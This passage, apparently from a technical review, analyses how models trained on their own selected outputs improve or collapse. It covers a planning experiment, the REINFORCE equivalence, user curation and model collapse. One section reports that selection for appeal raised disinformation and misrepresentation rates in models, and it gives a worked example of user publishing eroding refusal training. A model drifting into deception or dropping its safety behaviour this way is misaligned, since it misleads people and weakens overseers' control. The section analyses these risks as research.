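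RRV and colleagues also tried distillation, training the model on 16 solutions per problem from the much larger QwQ-32B. After GRPO, the model first trained on its own solutions did better than the distilled one with 64 attempts per problem, and at least about as well with one. Its training data were more varied, and the distilled model had become wordy and repetitive. The self-trained model still had outside help, because each prompt described an approach and included four worked examples.

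## Repeated deployment and selection by users

In the cases so far, a developer chose the reward or the filter, but a similar loop can arise without anyone planning it. People publish the language model outputs they like and discard the rest. The developer of the next model then trains on web text that includes the published outputs. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody wrote down.

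Parts of this loop clearly exist. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Such text therefore reaches the pages that developers collect, but this doesn't show that people selected it for quality. It is most common on poorly connected sites, such as those of small businesses (27.5% of pages), and least common on the most central ones (11.6%). Selection is easier to see with images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how Midjourney offers four images per prompt and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset collected only the enlarged images.

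### The planning experiment

Corrêa and colleagues simulated the loop with Qwen3 4B, using a program that checks plans in place of the users. They generated 1,000 tasks in each of three domains: Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), Rovers (planning the work of robots on Mars) and Sokoban (pushing boxes to their goals in a maze). Each domain had its own series of models. One generation went as follows:

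1. The current model attempted every task, writing out its reasoning and a plan. Together these form a trace.
2. The program discarded the traces with invalid plans.
3. The valid traces joined those from all earlier generations. If a task had several, only the one with the shortest plan stayed, and ties went to the one with less reasoning.
4. SFT on this collection produced the next generation.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks each model solved, averaged over three runs:

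| | Base model | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 132.0 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 201.0 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 96.6 | 196% |
| Blocksworld, without selection | 52.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 53% |

The percentages are large partly because the base model was weak. The fifth generation still failed on 79% to 90% of the tasks, but it was much more consistent. In Rovers, the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 1 to 105.

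Corrêa and colleagues tested the model on the same tasks it was trained on, because they wanted to see how far it could get on a fixed set of problems using only its own solutions. Some of the gain could therefore come from memorising plans, but the model didn't memorise all of them. The Blocksworld training set for generation 5 contained 356 traces, at most one per task, and the model solved only 154 tasks, so it failed on most of the tasks whose solutions it had been trained on.

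The 356 traces also show that chance strongly affects which tasks a model solves, since five models together solved 356 tasks but none averaged more than 149. Giving the base model five attempts at each task would have shown how much of the improvement came from greater reliability. Plan length is better evidence of new skill. Most of the base model's Blocksworld plans had 20 steps or fewer, while generation 5 found many with up to 35. Different generations often found plans of the same length for the same task, so the longer plans probably belong to harder tasks.

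The reinforcement learning account does not easily explain the last row of the table. If every trace counts as a success, the average REINFORCE update is zero, yet the model solved 27 more tasks than at the start. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that it learned the planning language's syntax and became better at following instructions. Sharpening may also have contributed, since they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely outputs. Roughly a quarter of the Blocksworld gain may therefore not depend on the validator.

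### How far the equivalence with REINFORCE goes

Corrêa and colleagues support their claim with three propositions. The first is the familiar result that, on fresh samples, the gradient of SFT on valid traces points in the same direction as the gradient of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for valid traces and 0 for invalid ones.

The second proposition adds traces from an older model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If these make up a share $\lambda$ of the data, SFT acts like REINFORCE on the current model's valid traces with an effective reward of

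$$R_{\text{eff}}(x,y) \propto (1-\lambda) + \lambda\, \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

The formula leaves out the ratio of the two models' overall success rates, which changes the balance between old and new traces. According to the third proposition, iterative deployment is a special case of REINFORCE with binary rewards.

The effective reward is no longer binary, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that half the data come from an older model with the same success rate as the current one. The older model produced each of two valid traces, A and B, 10% of the time, while the current model produces A 40% of the time and B 1% of the time. The effective reward is then 0.625 for A and 5.5 for B, although both are equally valid. Training pulls the current model back towards the older model's output distribution, and the effective reward changes whenever the current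 model's weights change.

To recover the REINFORCE gradient from old traces, a trainer has to weight each trace by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, as Le Roux and colleagues explain. Trace A would then count four times and trace B a tenth of a time, whereas ordinary SFT counts each once. The importance weights in the second proposition therefore measure how far SFT departs from REINFORCE but don't correct the difference. Equal weights can still work better in practice, because a model trained with the correct weights is very slow to learn good answers that it rarely gives.

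The experiment departs further from the propositions because the reward for a trace depends on what other models have found. Under the shortest-plan rule, a valid 12-step plan is kept in the data until a later model finds a 10-step plan for the same task, and then it is dropped. This rule matters because performance got worse when Corrêa and colleagues kept several traces per task or broke ties at random.

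Keeping one trace per task also changes how much weight each task gets. After five attempts, a task with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of being in the data, and one with a 10% success rate has a 41% chance. The easier task therefore supplies 2.4 times as many traces on average, compared with five times as many under plain expected reward. This moves the objective towards the logarithm of the success rate, as averaging over correct answers does in filtered fine-tuning.

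Finally, the data are far from on-policy. Each generation makes two passes through a fixed set of traces, with one trace per update, so 356 traces produce more than 600 updates. According to the paper's appendix, every generation also restarts from the base model, although the main text describes training the latest model further. A more accurate description is Qin and Springenberg's lower bound on expected reward, which doesn't require fresh samples.

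### What repeated selection rewards

Ferbach and colleagues analyse the loop with users in it. In each round, the model produces $K$ outputs, and a user picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the user's reward for output $x$. With two outputs this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model, $p_{t+1}$, reproduces the distribution of the chosen outputs. When $K$ is very large,

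$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\, e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\, r(x)}.$$

This is the optimal RLHF policy with $\beta = 1/t$. So $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with a KL penalty that weakens every round, even though nobody has fitted a reward model or used a rejected output. In the earlier example of two responses with rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of the better one rises from 20% to 40% after one round and to almost 100% after ten. If users choose between only two outputs, the first round raises it only to 27%.

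Training only on selected outputs ends with the original model restricted to its highest-reward outputs. Mixing in real data prevents this. If half of each training set is the original data and $K$ is large, the probability of the better response settles at 44%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with mixing, the expected value of $e^r$ stays above its starting level and the model stays within a bounded distance of the original.

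Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces, rather than keeping them fixed. Training only on selected outputs can then lock in any output with a large enough early lead, because the model's outputs and its users' tastes keep reinforcing each other. If the training data also includes enough reference data, the process reaches the same outcome wherever it starts. Drifting tastes also make the reward depend on the model's weights, as it does when a model grades itself.

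### The safety argument

In the publishing loop, the reward consists of what people choose to share, so developers can't inspect and correct it as they can a reward model in RLHF. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this reward may conflict with safety training, and that a validator's biases may accumulate over generations.

For example, suppose a model refuses 95% of a certain kind of dangerous request and complies with 5%. Refusals are dull, so people are ten times as likely to publish an answer that complies as one that refuses. About 34% of the published answers would then comply. If the next model reproduced this proportion and people kept publishing in the same way, 84% of its published answers would comply.

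The planning experiment provides no evidence that real users select against safety training, because it had no human users and measured no safety behaviour. Corrêa and colleagues showed that selection by a reliable validator makes a model better at what the validator checks. The claim about users is a conjecture, and so is the idea that their influence is strong enough to matter. Published outputs are mixed with much other text, and developers usually do safety training after training on web text, which could reverse the effect.

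The closest experiment is by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the two texts, and SFT trained the model on the majority's choice. GPT-4o then checked new outputs for problems:

| Share of outputs with the problem | Qwen3 8B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
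|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, populism | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Social media, disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Social media, encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms, and the comparison is with untrained models, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning itself. The results also cover only one round. Still, selection for appeal mostly produced more false claims, although the readers never asked for them.

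Someone could also steer the loop on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated malicious selection with an image model and found that adding a limited amount of real data did not defend against it.

| | Planning experiment | Publishing by users |
|---|---|---|
| State | The task | The user's prompt |
| Action | A trace with a plan | A whole output |
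| Transition | None | None within a round; afterwards, tastes may change |
| Source of the reward | A validator, then plan length | What people choose to publish |
| Source of the data | All earlier generations | The web, with text by people and many models |
| Main assumptions | Old traces are still worth copying | People publish what they prefer; developers train on it |

The representation claim holds for both validation and publishing. The objective claim holds for the validator's verdicts, which are fixed in advance, but not for the shortest-plan rule. For publishing, it holds only while users' tastes stay fixed, if at all. Reversing those tastes would change the next model, so the reward matters even though no developer is pursuing it. The update claim fails in both cases because the training is supervised fine-tuning on old samples.

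### Model collapse and the effect of selection

Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the planning study, is better known for a 2024 paper in *Nature* that warned about such loops. He and his colleagues found that models deteriorate when they are trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output without any selection, which they called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages they distinguished. The model first loses rare content, and later its outputs shrink to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data.

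In such a loop, the damage comes from chance. A word that makes up one in 30,000 tokens is missing from a random sample of 30,000 tokens 37% of the time, and a simple model that has never seen the word can't bring it back. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this with a model that counts three-word sequences in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens. A calculation that uses only word frequencies and random sampling predicted the loss of rare words almost exactly. After twelve generations, the training text still contained this share of the original rare words:

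| Training data | Rare words left |
|---|---|
| The previous model's text | 20% |
| The same, with 10% new human text | 49% |
| The same, with 50% new human text | 86% |
| All data from every generation | 100% |
| The model's text, selected for plausibility by a reference model | 2% |
| The model's text, selected for rare words | 56% |

Selection can therefore make collapse much worse. A filter for plausible text removes unusual words faster than chance does. The filter for rare words preserved more of them, but the resulting model predicted human text less well than with no filter. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B over six generations and likewise found that the selection criterion matters. Keeping the documents with the least repetition left 42% more distinct three-word sequences than random selection did. Keeping the documents the model was most uncertain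 about had no significant effect on variety.

A verifier with outside knowledge can improve a model retrained on its own outputs, not just slow its decline. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its best outputs, as chosen by a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits. Image quality came close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000, while retraining without the verifier badly damaged the generator. For linear regression, they prove that the model's estimate converges to the verifier's, so with a slightly biased verifier the model can improve at first and then stall or get worse.

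A plan validator makes no such errors, and Corrêa and colleagues saw no sign of collapse in ten generations. But selection may not be the reason, because their design had two other safeguards. It kept valid traces from every generation, and in Le's experiment keeping all past data was enough to preserve the rare words without any selection. It also restarted from the pretrained model each generation. When Le did this with a small language model, 59% of rare words survived ten generations, compared with a predicted 33%, probably because the pretrained weights kept supplying them. Corrêa and colleagues' run without selection didn't collapse within five generations either.

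Corrêa and colleagues' measurements could also miss a loss of variety. A task counts as solved whether the model can produce one valid plan or twenty, and a model that always produces the same valid plan for a task would score very well on the number of tasks solved in all three runs. They leave open whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it.
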